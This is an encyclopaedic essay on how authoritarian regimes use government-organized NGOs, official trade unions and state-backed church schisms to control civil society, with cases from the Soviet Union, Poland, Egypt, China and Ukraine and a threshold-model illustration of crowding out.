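# Regime-Organized NGOs and Official Religious Bodies as Means of Controlling Civil Society

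## What regime-organized groups are and how they affect independent ones

Civil society consists of the associations people form outside the state, the family and business, such as unions, charities, churches and campaign groups. Authoritarian rulers have reason to be wary of these associations, because members get to know one another, learn to organize, and may eventually want something from the government. Yet more than two-thirds of authoritarian countries permitted civil society organizations in 2015, according to Heiss (2018) in *NGOs and Authoritarianism*. One reason is that relying on force is risky, since a secret police strong enough to crush every association may also be strong enough to stage a coup. Another is that non-governmental organizations (NGOs) often run clinics and schools that the state cannot or will not provide.

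Many of these governments set up, license or take over associations. An official body is any association, union, church or clerical council that the state created, licenses or staffs. A government-organized non-governmental organization, or GONGO, is an official body that presents itself as independent even though a government set it up or steers it. An independent group chooses its own leaders, aims and sources of funding, without control by the state or any other outside sponsor.

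Co-optation means winning over possible opponents with posts, money or access instead of punishing them. Channelling means steering demands that would have gone to independent groups into bodies the regime controls. Crowding out is the loss of members, money, attention or legal room that independent groups suffer because a sponsored rival exists. They do not always occur together. For example, a state union may channel wage complaints effectively in a country that has no independent union to crowd out.

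### The term and Naím's warning

Indonesian NGOs reportedly coined the word GONGO, which was in general use by the late 1980s. President Suharto's Indonesia was a likely place for it to start. By the end of that decade the regime controlled a set of umbrella organizations, one each for farmers, workers, women, sailors, officials and other groups, and it tolerated three political parties. Independent groups avoided the English term NGO, which many people took to mean "anti-government", and called themselves self-reliant community development institutions.

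Governments organized such groups before there was a word for them, and democracies have done it too. In the 1950s a West German ministry paid for "Eastern bureaux" of parties, churches and unions as part of its Cold War policy towards the East. In 1967 Alan Pifer, president of the Carnegie Corporation, an American foundation, described a type of organization in the United States that looked like a voluntary association but owed its existence and most of its money to the government. He saw nothing sinister in this and thought such organizations gave the government specialized services and some independent judgment, though they still had to answer to it.

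Forty years later Naím (2007), the editor of the magazine *Foreign Policy*, took a darker view. In *Democracy's Dangerous Impostors*, he granted that some gongos are benign and others irrelevant, but thought many are dangerous. He argued that undemocratic governments use them at home to manage politics while appearing democratic, and that in much of the former Soviet Union gongos were "crowding out and muddling" the voices of legitimate groups. Abroad, gongos lobby the United Nations while posing as citizens' associations. His examples included the Russian youth group Nashi, the Sudanese Human Rights Organization, and Chongryon, a federation of pro-North Korean groups in Japan.

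Naím also counted the National Endowment for Democracy as a gongo because of who funds it. The Endowment, a private nonprofit created in 1983, gives US government money to democratic causes around the world. Naím sat on its board and defended it on the grounds that its programmes and accounts are open and its directors are unpaid and independent. The governments in Moscow and Beijing saw it as foreign interference. Naím conceded that readers had little reason to take a board member's word for it, and proposed independent agencies that would rate NGOs on their backers, independence, goals and record, much as credit rating agencies rate borrowers. That comparison looks weaker since the financial crisis of 2008, when many highly rated securities failed. But he had identified a problem with the term. If government money alone makes an organization a gongo, the label covers a great many organizations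 that nobody would call impostors.

### Impostors or hybrids

Hasmath, Hildebrandt and Hsu (2019), in *Conceptualizing government-organized non-governmental organizations*, tried to get past the argument over which NGOs are "real". Their working definition of a GONGO is an organization that began at the government's behest and whose leaders the government chooses. By this definition, the National Endowment for Democracy is arguably a doubtful case, if its directors are as independent as Naím maintains.

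Hasmath and colleagues also warn against overemphasizing origins, because organizations change. Their typology therefore classifies groups by both their origin and the current strength of their government ties. A prototypical GONGO has a government origin and strong ties. A spun-off GONGO has the same origin but weaker ties now, like the March of Dimes, which began as a polio charity in Franklin Roosevelt's White House and later moved on to birth defects. Grassroots NGOs have no government origin and only weak ties. A GiNGO, or government-influenced NGO, started independently and then grew close to the state, as did the Amity Foundation in China and CARE in Britain. This last category is important for unions and churches because a state can take over a body it did not found and gain much the same control as if it had.

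Their comparison of GONGOs with NGOs starts with power, and first with money. Médecins Sans Frontières drew 89 per cent of its revenue from about 5.7 million private donors. CARE USA received just over 41 per cent of its 2014 funding from the US and host governments. The Beijing NGO Association for International Exchanges is funded entirely by the government. Dependence is therefore a matter of degree, and its effect on an organization's credibility varies by country. In liberal democracies, closeness to the government makes the public suspicious. Under authoritarian rule, people expect some link with the state, and the link can even help an organization. The China Youth Development Foundation, for example, has used its ties to the Communist Youth League to raise its standing with the people it serves.

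GONGOs and NGOs both put issues on the agenda, supply expertise to negotiators, lend legitimacy to causes and check whether agreements work. NGOs do this by lobbying, using the media and mobilizing opinion, while GONGOs mostly press officials in private. Hasmath and colleagues think working from the inside is often more efficient, but if a GONGO's new programme succeeds, a ministry may absorb it, as has happened in China. Unlike many NGOs, a GONGO knows whom it must answer to, but its advice cannot serve as an outside check on the government that runs it.

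Case studies support both the view that regime-organized groups are tools of control and the view that they do useful work. Wiktorowicz (2002) described Jordan's royal NGOs as infiltrating and controlling the rest of civil society. Mulligan (2007) found that Azam, a development and environment GONGO in Malaysia, could achieve its environmental goals although two of its three objectives served the government. Wu (2003) treated Chinese environmental GONGOs as a cheap way for the state to meet real needs, and noted that some were becoming more independent of it.

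These findings conflict less than they seem to. Azam's record is evidence that a GONGO can do useful work, but it doesn't show whether nearby independent groups lost members or funding as a result. A well-run GONGO may even harm its rivals more than a badly run one, because people have better reasons to join it. Hasmath and colleagues leave open whether GONGOs will displace NGOs or add to the variety of organizations.

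### How an official body weakens its rivals

The bluntest method is a legal monopoly. The state requires associations to register, makes registration depend on approval, often from a sponsor inside the government, and reserves a field for the body it trusts. Anyone who organizes in that field outside the licensed body then breaks the law, whatever their cause. Political scientists call the arrangement state corporatism when the state licenses one association per interest and controls its leaders. China's law on foreign NGOs, in force since January 2017, also requires each foreign NGO to have a supervising unit, typically a ministry or a government-run NGO, so an official body can decide whether a possible competitor is allowed in. A registration requirement alone is weak evidence of such control. In Heiss's data on 98 countries from 1990 to 2013, nearly three-quarters of autocracies required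 registration, but democracies were also adding requirements from the early 2000s, though autocracies made registration far more burdensome.

Regime-organized groups can draw members and money away from independent groups even without a ban. The official body offers benefits that an independent group cannot match, such as premises, services or safety from the police, and people with limited time join the group that provides them. Heiss describes a sports club in Ramallah that, after the Oslo accords of the 1990s, became a community office with a direct connection to Yasser Arafat's Palestinian National Authority. Its members could get medical assistance there. Donors respond to similar pressures. According to figures that Hasmath and colleagues cite, about 40 per cent of the US$800 million that the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria disbursed in China before it left in 2013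 went to GONGOs. It is unknown how much of that money independent groups could otherwise have won or lawfully accepted. Funding can also harm its recipients. Brown and Korten (1989) warned in *Understanding voluntary organizations*, a World Bank guide for donors, that badly applied funding can destroy the voluntary spirit of all but the most self-aware groups.

An official body also gathers information. People join, attend meetings and complain, and staff pass the complaints upward. Officials learn which grievances are widespread and who voices them, so they can resolve the easy ones and monitor the people who raise the rest. Hasmath and colleagues describe Chinese GONGOs as "transmission belts" between state, party and citizens, and suggest that a government may also use a GONGO to try out a policy it can later disown. Infiltration, meaning secret collaborators inside a group that still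 looks independent, provides the same kind of information. These activities are harder to document than funding because the files usually stay closed while the regime lasts.

Splitting begins with an offer of recognition or a grant to part of a movement. Leaders who accept now have something to lose. Those who refuse look like extremists, so it becomes dangerous for the leaders who accepted to cooperate with them. Heiss describes a general pattern in which association leaders stop building ties with one another and with their communities, and instead build them upward, to whoever funds them. Many Palestinian association leaders did this under Arafat. The same thing happened in Russia in the 1990s, when local groups competed for large amounts of money from foreign donors who wanted to promote democracy and a strong civil society. Splitting can therefore happen without a hostile plan, or even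 a government's involvement, and a weak network of independent groups is poor evidence that a regime set out to weaken it.

Finally, an official body can speak in the public's name. In 2003 Kyrgyzstan's Association of Non-commercial and Nongovernmental Organizations ran a national petition drive asking President Askar Akayev, in power since 1991, to run again. In Myanmar the wives of the junta's top generals ran a Women's Affairs Federation that attacked the opposition leader Aung San Suu Kyi. This works when listeners cannot tell a GONGO from an independent group. At United Nations meetings, where GONGOs hold observer or consultative status, a government can in effect speak twice. According to the UNESCO Encyclopaedia's *Non-Governmental Organizations*, an NGO's claim to be the voice of the people is plausible only under authoritarian governments. A false claim to speak for the people is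 also most useful there, though it may not be enough to keep a leader in power, since Akayev was out of office by the time Naím wrote about the petition.

The combined effect of these methods is uncertain. Heiss notes that researchers do not yet know whether restrictive NGO laws help autocrats stay in office longer. One difficulty is that the effect of diverting people may depend heavily on who is diverted.

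### An illustration: whom the official body draws off

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) modeled situations in which joining gets safer as more people join. His main example was riots, and he also mentioned strikes. Each person has a threshold, the number or share of others who must join first. People with low thresholds have much to gain or little to fear, and the person with threshold 0 will start alone. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that has joined by step t, and F(x) the share whose threshold is x or lower. Then r(t+1) = F(r(t)), and joining stops when F(r) = r.

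In Granovetter's example, each person in a crowd of 100 has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 joins, which brings in the person with threshold 1, and so on until all 100 have joined. As an illustration, suppose the crowd is deciding whether to join an independent union, and an official union recruits some of them first.

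| Whom the official union draws off | People left | How many join the independent union |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 100 |
| The ten with thresholds 10 to 19 | 90 | 10 |
| The ten with thresholds 90 to 99 | 90 | 90 |
| Only the person with threshold 10 | 99 | 10 |

When the ten people with thresholds 10 to 19 are diverted, those with thresholds 0 to 9 still join the independent union, but the process stops there because the next most willing person will join only once there are 20 members. If the ten most cautious people are diverted instead, the union loses only those ten, so who is diverted matters more than how many. Diverting just the person with threshold 10 would also stop the process at ten members, but one extra recruit from outside would then be enough to get everyone else to join. If all ten people with thresholds 10 to 19 were diverted, it would take ten outside recruits.

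This crowd is unusually fragile because its thresholds are evenly spaced, but sudden jumps can happen without even spacing. Granovetter also tried a bell-shaped distribution with an average threshold of 25. As he widened the spread of thresholds, the number who joined rose slowly to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

Real crowds differ from this one in ways that affect the result. When Granovetter simulated the evenly spaced crowd with friends having more influence than strangers, the most common outcome fell from 100 joiners to one under most settings. He also drew crowds of 100 at random from a large population with the same even spread, and slightly more than half ended with one joiner or none. An independent union might therefore fail even without an official rival. However, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual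 behaviour makes outcomes less sensitive to small changes in a group's make-up. A few people who join earlier than their thresholds predict can fill a gap in the thresholds and prompt others to join.

The model also takes thresholds as given, and its simple form assumes that everyone can see how many have joined and that nobody leaves. A regime does not know each person's threshold, so unless its informants are good, the official union may attract mainly cautious people, whose absence changes little. Membership can also change people. They meet colleagues with the same complaints, learn to run a meeting, and may later protest together. Heiss points out that state-sponsored unions in Egypt and Tunisia were among the most active anti-government protesters in the 2011 uprisings.

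## Official trade unions since 1920

The official trade union emerged from an argument among Russia's Communists in the winter of 1920 to 1921. They were winning the civil war, but industry had collapsed. The Party programme of 1919 had promised that the unions would eventually manage the whole economy. All the main factions quoted that promise, but they disagreed about how soon the unions should take over and who would then control them.

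Leon Trotsky, who had built the Red Army, wanted to absorb the unions into the state. In January 1920 he and Lenin asked Bolshevik union leaders to accept the militarization of labour, under which the state could assign workers to jobs much as it did soldiers. According to Brinton, a libertarian socialist writer, only two of the sixty or more leaders agreed. Trotsky's *On the Role and Tasks of Trade Unions* (1921) argued that the merger of unions and state was already half complete. The state used the unions to register workers, place them in jobs, set their output norms and pay, and punish breaches of discipline. But the unions had little say in running industry, and Trotsky proposed to correct this by gradually turning them into state agencies that managed production. He thought higher output served workers best, so union leaders should act as organizers of the economy rather than bargain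 with the government.

The Workers' Opposition, a Party faction led by Alexander Shliapnikov and Alexandra Kollontai, complained in *The Tasks of the Trade Unions* (1921) that the unions' influence had fallen to zero. It proposed that workers in each factory elect a committee to manage it, and that a national congress of producers, organized through the unions, elect the body in charge of the economy. Kollontai (1921) defended the plan in *The Workers Opposition*, arguing that Communists should not expect managers trained under capitalism to invent communist production, just as the first capitalists did not ask the overseers of feudal estates to design wage labour. Trotsky objected that the plan would disrupt relations among factories and deprive the Party of its leading influence over the unions and the economy. He was surely right about the Party, since managers elected by producers would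 have had a power base outside it.

Lenin, who headed the government, rejected both positions. Trotsky had asked why workers in a workers' state should need protection, and against whom. Lenin (1921), in *The Trade Unions, The Present Situation And Trotsky's Mistakes*, answered that Russia was a workers' and peasants' state with a bureaucratic twist, so workers needed protection from it. He wanted the unions, which he called a school of communism, to provide that protection and also win workers over to the state. The Party contained only a minority of workers, and he said it could not govern without "transmission belts" running from it to the working class, and from there to the peasants. Lenin mostly described influence flowing downward, but he also praised the union leader Mikhail Tomsky for raising a howl when something was hurting the workers, even if nobody yet knew what it was.

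Lenin's side won easily. At a miners' congress in January 1921 the Communist delegates gave his platform 137 votes, the Workers' Opposition 62 and Trotsky 8. In March the Tenth Party Congress adopted Lenin's position and banned Kollontai's pamphlet. The resolution, Lenin's *The Role of the Trade Unions under the Proletarian Dictatorship* (1921), called a rapid merger with the state a great political mistake and promised elections for union posts. But it also put the choice of leading union officials under Party supervision, as Trotsky's draft had done, which supports Kollontai's claim that the Party's leaders differed only over method.

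Soviet unions kept some independence during the 1920s, when strikes took place even at state enterprises. But the Party could remove union leaders who resisted it. Deutscher (1950), in *Soviet Trade Unions*, relates that Tomsky opposed giving managers sole power over wages and was soon sent on a "mission" to Turkestan. He returned, then lost the leadership for good after opposing Stalin's industrialization drive in 1928. By 1940 absenteeism was a crime, and union officers who hesitated to enforce the law faced prosecution.

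### Schmitter's definition and the Soviet case

The political scientist Schmitter (1974), in *Still the Century of Corporatism?*, gave the standard definition of corporatism, which has nine elements. He had studied Brazil and Portugal most closely, but Sweden and Switzerland also fitted the definition. He therefore distinguished between societal corporatism, in which associations develop these elements through competition, agreement or pressure from below, and state corporatism, in which the state imposes them. The table compares state corporatism with the Soviet unions of about 1980, as Ruble (1983), in *The Applicability of Corporatist Models to the Study of Soviet Politics*, and Clarke (2005), in *Post-socialist trade unions*, describe them.

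| Element | Under state corporatism | Soviet unions, about 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Limited number | The government restricts how many associations exist | 32 unions for more than 130 million members |
| Singular | The state eliminates parallel associations | One union per economic sector |
| Compulsory | The state requires membership by law or decree | Automatic membership, about 98 per cent of the workforce |
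| Noncompetitive | State arbitration and repression prevent rivalry | No competition for members |
| Hierarchical | The state centralizes the associations | Higher committees controlled lower officers |
| Divided by function | The state draws the occupational categories | Everyone in a sector shared a union, whatever their job |
| State recognition | A condition of forming and operating | Unions formed part of the Party-state |
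| Monopoly of representation | The state grants it | Granted in return for supporting Party programmes |
| Controls on leaders and demands | The state imposes them | The Party screened leaders, and its policies were off limits |

Schmitter classified the Soviet Union as "monist" rather than state corporatist, although it seems to fit state corporatism almost perfectly. In a monist system, a single party rather than the state creates and pays for the associations, selects them by ideology, and expects them to mobilize support as well as limit their demands. He also associated state corporatism with weak ruling parties, whereas the Soviet party was strong.

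Ruble found state corporatism the closest fit but thought it obscured some real politics. Union officials argued for better working conditions while other officials wanted harsher discipline. Union bodies also fought one another. For example, factory unions in Leningrad resisted when the regional union council pressed them to share their resorts with workers from other plants. But a union could contest only a manager's mistake, not the Party policy behind it, because official doctrine held that the state's policies served workers by definition. In January 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, visited a Moscow machine-tool plant, where a forewoman told him that men soon left her tedious, unautomated workshop while women stayed. Neither of them suggested that this might be a wider problem, though industries that employed mostly women generally received less investment and paid less.

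### How the monopoly worked

Members voted for their factory committees, but only after union and Party officials had drawn up a list with exactly as many candidates as seats. The meeting accepted or rejected the whole list by voice vote, then voted for or against each candidate by secret ballot. Candidates rarely lost. At any nationally significant enterprise, the union's central committee picked the chairman before the formal election. A chairman's career therefore depended more on superiors than on members. One union official told Ruble that the Party "does not bother with small change," and it seldom needed to intervene directly.

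Benefits gave people a reason to belong. Harvard International Review's *The State of the Unions* reports that members paid dues of one per cent of earnings and got help with housing, medical services and welfare. Clarke adds kindergarten places, holiday vouchers and scarce consumer goods. Ruble puts the value of union-administered and state-supported benefits for industrial workers at 69 rubles a month in 1979, more than a third of the average industrial wage of 180 rubles. The unions earned less gratitude than might be expected, because they took the blame for shortages of what they distributed and members suspected them of favouring managers and their own officials.

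Soviet law did not formally ban strikes, but it gave strikers no protection, and they had no organization of their own. Troops shot dead more than twenty people in Novocherkassk in 1962 after a strike over pay and prices. The authorities also settled many grievances quickly to stop them from spreading.

Besides providing benefits, Soviet unions could ask for the removal of managers who broke labour law. Ruble collected the available figures but calls them incomplete and contradictory. According to one source, about 10,000 managers lost their jobs this way in 1976. Another lists 6,174 managers punished in 1979, of whom only 146 were removed, and a third lists 3,093 punished and 200 removed in 1980. The later figures suggest that unions could get managers reprimanded but seldom dismissed. The record on safety was worse. A survey of just 5 per cent of the establishments under the Russian republic's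 education ministry found more than 30,000 safety violations in 1978 and 1979, but only 149 administrators in the ministry's institutions were fined in 1979.

### Poland breaks the monopoly

Poland adopted Soviet-style centralized unions in 1949, and by 1980 they had about 12 million members, almost every employee in the country. That August, after price rises, strikers at the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk got the government to agree to independent unions. On 17 September, representatives of 35 strike committees formed a single national union, Solidarity. It had 2.5 million members by early October, according to Counterfire, a British socialist website. Britain's trade union federation, the TUC, puts its eventual membership at 9.5 million, one in three Poles of working age. The old unions lost members so quickly that their central council dissolved in December 1980.

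Poland's official unions had enrolled nearly all workers, including the people most likely to join a protest early under Granovetter's model, but membership did not keep them from joining the strikes of 1980. Because membership was automatic, the regime could learn little from it about workers' loyalty. Once the strikes had made it safe to switch to Solidarity, workers had few reasons to stay in the official unions.

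The Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981 and outlawed Solidarity the following year, though the union survived underground with help from the Catholic Church. A law of October 1982 allowed new unions loyal to the authorities. According to Eurofound's *Declining trade union density examined*, these unions had more autonomy than those elsewhere in the Soviet bloc, and in January 1984 they formed a federation, the All-Poland Alliance of Trade Unions (OPZZ). Solidarity's underground leaders called for a boycott. By 1986 OPZZ had 5.6 million members, which was a large number given its compromised origin but only 45.5 per cent of workers, even with Solidarity banned. OPZZ outlived the regime and remained one of Poland's main union organizations.

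### Egypt's single federation

Egypt's trade union monopoly dates from 1957, when Gamal Abdel Nasser's government backed the creation of a single federation. The law later confined unions to one national hierarchy headed by the federation. The federation's leaders generally sided with the government in disputes, so workers who wanted to strike had to do so without their support.

In December 2007 Egyptian property-tax collectors camped outside government offices in Cairo and won a large pay rise. They then turned their strike committee into a union, which the government recognized in April 2009 as the first independent one in half a century. Other groups followed, and during the uprising of January 2011 several of them announced a federation to rival the official one. Heiss counts Egypt's state-sponsored unions among the protesters that year, which is truer of their ordinary members than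 of the official federation, whose leaders supported President Hosni Mubarak.

Solidarity enrolled most of the Polish workforce within about a year. Egypt's independent unions never enrolled a comparable share, and the old federation kept its offices, funds and members in state industry. The authorities contained the independent unions without martial law. A 2017 law made existing independent unions register again under demanding conditions, and many failed to do so.

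### The All-China Federation of Trade Unions

The All-China Federation of Trade Unions (ACFTU) dates from 1925. After the revolution it developed along Soviet lines. It had some independence at first, then came under strict Party control, and stopped functioning during the Cultural Revolution. It later returned as the only legal union organization, with nearly universal membership in urban state enterprises.

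During the Tiananmen Square protests in the spring of 1989, workers in Beijing set up the independent Beijing Workers' Autonomous Federation. The government crushed it in June and jailed its leaders. Some ACFTU officials had also joined the protests, and the Party tightened its control over the ACFTU but also raised its status. In July the ACFTU's president, Ni Zhifu, argued that unions should not act merely as agents of the government, because they needed workers' confidence to leave no opening for independent unions. Officials are rarely so open about crowding out independent unions, and his argument also supports making an official union better at its job.

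The ACFTU became a more effective lobbyist. The Labour Ministry preferred individual contracts, but the ACFTU pushed for collective agreements, and the Labour Law of 1994 provided for them. In 1997 its president joined the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body. Clarke, who compared China with Russia, found much less change inside firms. He had done fieldwork in Russia with local research teams since 1991, but his evidence on China was thinner, consisting of published research, discussions with specialists and a three-week field trip in 2002. Enterprise unions in both countries still worked as a branch of management, and managers had often appointed their officers. Collective contracts in China rarely gave workers anything beyond what law or custom already provided.

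Clarke's comparison suggests that Party control alone does not explain why official unions depend on management. Russia's official unions declared independence from the Communist Party in the late 1980s but continued to depend on management. New Russian unions founded as alternatives often made similar compromises with employers. Clarke concludes that the main obstacle is structural. This seems right, but his study does not compare similar firms with and without unions, so it cannot show how much an official union raises or lowers pay.

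In May 2010, workers at a Honda transmission plant in Foshan, in southern China, struck for higher pay and demanded a union that represented them. Staff from the local official union scuffled with them. The strikers still won about 500 yuan more a month, roughly a third of a regular worker's wage, and strikes spread to other factories. Provincial union leaders then allowed workers at the plant to elect some of their representatives. The reformed official union negotiated another substantial raise in 2011, but only after the unofficial strike had made it useful to both sides.

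In 2018, workers at Jasic, a welding-equipment maker in Shenzhen, tried to form a branch of the official All-China Federation of Trade Unions (ACFTU), rather than an independent union. The company fired the organizers, and police detained them and many of their supporters.

At its centenary in 2025, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions (ACFTU) had about 300 million members and was trying to recruit delivery riders, drivers and others who work through online platforms. These workers often have no conventional employer, so it is hard to recruit them by the old method of enrolling a whole workplace through its management. The ACFTU offers them rest stations, legal help and other services, and has pressed platform companies to negotiate over pay and working conditions. Platform workers still have no legal right to form a union outside the ACFTU.

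## State-backed schisms and loyalist priests, 1922 to 1961

In 1922 the Bolsheviks set out to split the Russian Orthodox Church with the help of clergy who already belonged to it. They did not want to found a church of their own, because they wanted religion to die out. A new church would also have been harder to establish than a trade union. A government can enrol people in a union through their workplaces, but believers expect familiar services and bishops whom other bishops recognize.

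### The plan of 1922

A famine gave them their opportunity. The government began seizing church valuables to pay for relief, and Patriarch Tikhon, the head of the Church, opposed giving up sacred objects such as chalices. *Counter-reformation in Russian Orthodoxy* (Freeze 1995) describes a secret letter of 19 March in which Lenin urged a frontal attack. He thought most peasants would side with the government or be in no condition to help the clergy. The next day the Politburo, the Party's top committee, ordered secret commissions at the centre and in the provinces to run the confiscations (Kamenev 1922, *Politburo Plans the Campaign*).

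On 30 March Trotsky wrote a note on how to use the clergy who were willing to cooperate. According to the encyclopaedia article *Living Church*, he proposed a "reformation" under the Soviet banner, in which these clergy would overthrow the Church's counter-revolutionary leaders. The government would then turn their project into a "miscarriage" before the clergy came to their senses. The Politburo approved the plan, and the GPU, the secret police, carried out most of it. Trotsky intended the official church to fail once it had served its purpose, unlike the official unions, which he wanted to end up managing industry.

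He was flexible about the method, and in a report of 24 May he discussed three ways to disorganize the Church: a loyal patriarch, a reformist synod, or no central administration at all. The Politburo endorsed the report. *Top secret. Keep in secret* (Ivanov, 2022) published the minutes of a commission under Trotsky that dealt with the schism from May to October.

A GPU section under Yevgeny Tuchkov was responsible for instigating the split. The state had to hide its part, because believers were unlikely to follow priests the police had chosen. In a telegram of 29 May about the operation, the senior GPU officer Vyacheslav Menzhinsky urged extreme caution, so that nobody could accuse the Soviet authorities of interfering in religion. The telegram was unknown until a Russian church university published *It is necessary to act with extreme caution* (2024).

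### Reformers and the takeover in May

The plan exploited an old quarrel within the Orthodox Church. Parish priests may marry, but bishops come from the celibate monastic clergy, so a married priest could not become a bishop. A widowed priest could not remarry. In 1905 a group of 32 priests in St Petersburg proposed making married priests eligible as bishops. According to Roslof's *Living Church Movement*, they joined Christian socialists in calling for more democracy in the Church, its separation from the state, and services in modern Russian instead of Old Church Slavonic.

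Many other priests wanted reform. In a later study of diocesan congresses, *Прелюдия к революции в Церкви*, Freeze found that many of them demanded far-reaching changes during the revolution of 1905 to 1907. Some called for parishioners to control parish money and choose their priests, though support for this fell as the laity grew more assertive. In May 1917 an assembly of clergy and laity in Mogilev declared that a bishop need not be a monk.

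Grul (2019) argues in *Vvedenskii's Renovationism* that the reform movement of 1922, known as Renovationism or the Living Church, was much more than a government creation. He relies mainly on the writings of the priest Alexander Vvedensky, one of its leaders, and on the earlier debates. These sources are good evidence that some reformers were sincere, but they do not explain how a minority with little support in 1917 came to run the Church five years later. The police files are a better guide to that.

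Walters describes the takeover in *The Living Church 1922-1946*. On 9 May 1922 the authorities indicted Tikhon for anti-Soviet activity. Three days later Vvedensky, Vladimir Krasnitsky and three other Renovationists made the first of three visits to him in custody. On 16 May he agreed to step down and named Metropolitan Agafangel of Yaroslavl as his deputy. Agafangel could not get to Moscow, so the visitors announced that Tikhon had given them full powers, and set up a Higher Church Administration under Bishop Antonin Granovsky. When Agafangel protested, the authorities arrested him.

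According to Roslof, parish clergy responded well to the proposed reforms, but bishops and laity overwhelmingly rejected them. The movement split almost at once. Krasnitsky's group mainly wanted power for parish priests, Antonin promised ordinary believers a greater voice, and Vvedensky added Christian socialism. The government needed the movement to survive long enough to weaken Tikhon, so it forced the factions to reconcile.

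In October 1922 Tuchkov told the Party commission on church policy that Tikhon's supporters were driving Renovationists out of diocesan offices. The commission ordered a relentless struggle against Tikhon's supporters and a purge of the parish councils, with the GPU's help. By the time a Renovationist national council met in the spring of 1923, the movement controlled nearly 70 per cent of Russia's Orthodox parish churches, according to Roslof, and all but four or five of those in Moscow, according to Walters. The council stripped Tikhon of his clerical rank, abolished the patriarchate, allowed married bishops and declared capitalism a mortal sin.

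### Why the parishioners left

On 14 June 1923 the Politburo approved terms for Tikhon's release. He had to repent of his crimes against Soviet power, declare his loyalty and accept certain reforms. He recanted two days later and was free by the end of the month. Believers rallied to him, many bishops followed, and the Renovationists dropped most of their reforms to try to stop the losses.

Historians give different reasons for Tikhon's release. Roslof thinks the government had begun to worry about Renovationism's strength. Walters points to foreign pressure, and suggests that officials may have realized that only Tikhon commanded mass support. Freeze cites the proposal to release him, in which Emelian Yaroslavsky, a leading anti-religious official, aimed to weaken the whole Church, including the Renovationists. Freeze's explanation is the best documented of these and fits Trotsky's note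 of the previous year, though foreign pressure may have affected the timing.

By early 1925 the Renovationists held about a third of Russia's churches. According to their own records from about 1927, they held 6,245 of 28,743 parishes, or 22 per cent. Their share was much lower in central Russia, at 8.5 per cent in Moscow diocese, 2.6 per cent in Yaroslavl, and 1.5 per cent in Tver and Nizhny Novgorod.

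Even these low figures overstate the Renovationists' following, because they count parishes rather than people. Under the standard Soviet lease, the parish council was responsible for the church building and could elect the clergy, so whoever controlled the council controlled the church. A parish could therefore change sides on paper while its members went elsewhere to pray. Freeze found that many Renovationist parishes had few lay members and owed their status to official favour. Walters adds that the movement often could not find the 20 people the law required to keep a church open. In August 1923, one parish voted 188 to 12 to keep the old ritual. If its priest and council had joined the Renovationists, the statistics would still have counted the whole parish as Renovationist.

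Some of the best evidence that believers rejected the Renovationist movement comes from the police. In December 1922 the GPU reported that the movement had affected only the city of Vologda and made virtually no impression on the surrounding countryside. Another report, on Petrograd, described peasants who regarded Tikhon as a martyr and the progressive clergy as traitors and Soviet agents. The GPU was backing the Renovationists, so it had little reason to invent their failure. Its explanations are less trustworthy, because police reports often blamed such attitudes on "bourgeois" agitators.

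The suspicion of Soviet control was well founded. Krasnitsky sent Tuchkov draft resolutions for the church council to approve. The council's adoption of the Western calendar, which moved the dates of church feasts, also followed a decision by the Party commission on 6 March 1923. Mazyrin (2025), in *The Soviet Renovationist Schism and the Problem of the Transition*, likewise blames the government for the change. Mazyrin is an Orthodox priest openly hostile to both the Communists and the Renovationists, but Freeze's archival evidence supports him on this point.

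Collaboration put parishioners off, but so, apparently, did any change to their worship, whoever proposed it. They did not desert Tikhon when he too professed loyalty to the Soviet state after his release. But when he also endorsed the new calendar, as he had promised the government, they objected so strongly that by December he was letting parishes keep the old one. Walters thinks the movement's main weakness was that it belonged to intellectuals and never won over ordinary believers.

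State support had become a liability, and in July 1924 the Party commission told the secret police to avoid openly backing the Renovationists and to check their denunciations of Tikhon's followers before arresting anyone. The movement was still useful to the state in 1927, when Renovationists helped to bring about the arrest of many Orthodox bishops. That July Metropolitan Sergius, who had briefly joined the Living Church and now led the patriarchal Church, publicly identified the patriarchal Church with the Soviet state's "joys and successes". Having a rival church to favour probably made it easier for the state to extract such declarations, but so did imprisonment, and nobody can separate the two effects.

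The purges of the 1930s struck both churches. In September 1943 Stalin let the patriarchal bishops restore a national administration, and a month later he approved a plan to merge the Renovationist parishes into the patriarchal church. Vvedensky objected, but almost all his remaining colleagues gave in, and the movement ended with his death in 1946. Von Geldern argues in *Living Church* that the movement's collaboration permanently discredited changes that the Church badly needed. For decades, believers used "Renovationist" to mean a religious traitor. The official body thus drew members away from independent reformers and also discredited them, because anyone who later proposed the same changes sounded like a police agent.

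### Lviv and the loyalist Catholics

After the war the Soviet government used the patriarchal Church to absorb the Ukrainian Greek Catholic Church, which worshipped in the Eastern manner but had accepted the pope's authority since the Union of Brest in 1596. In April 1945 Soviet police arrested its leader, Metropolitan Josyf Slipyj, and his fellow bishops. The priest Havryil Kostelnyk then formed an "initiative group" for union with the Orthodox, and the authorities recognized this group as the Greek Catholic Church's only legitimate leadership. In March 1946 just over 200 priests and a few laymen met in Lviv, annulled the Union of Brest and joined the Russian Orthodox Church. None of the arrested bishops took part, and two members of Kostelnyk's group had secretly become Orthodox bishops the month before.

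Unlike Orthodox believers, who could leave the Renovationists for Tikhon in 1923, Greek Catholics had no lawful church to return to, so official membership is an even worse guide to their wishes. Their Church survived underground until the Soviet government allowed it to register again in 1989. Czechoslovakia dissolved its Greek Catholic Church in much the same way in 1950. During the reforms of 1968 it let the parishes choose, and 205 of 292 voted to return to Rome.

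Roman Catholics in Poland presented a bigger problem, since they made up about 95 per cent of the population. Valkenier (1956), in *The Catholic Church in Communist Poland, 1945-1955*, describes a cautious policy in which the regime attacked the Vatican, accused the clergy of subversion, transferred church schools and charities to the state or to state-controlled groups, and supported Catholics who would challenge the bishops.

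The best known of these were laymen. In the autumn of 1945 Bolesław Piasecki, who had led a fascist movement before the war, organized a group of "Social Catholics" to reconcile Catholicism with Marxism. Many of his old followers joined him. The regime let the group publish a weekly, *Dziś i Jutro*, and from March 1947 a daily newspaper. That year it also sent members of the group as envoys to the Vatican, but the pope refused to see them. The bishops replied that they alone could speak for Catholicism.

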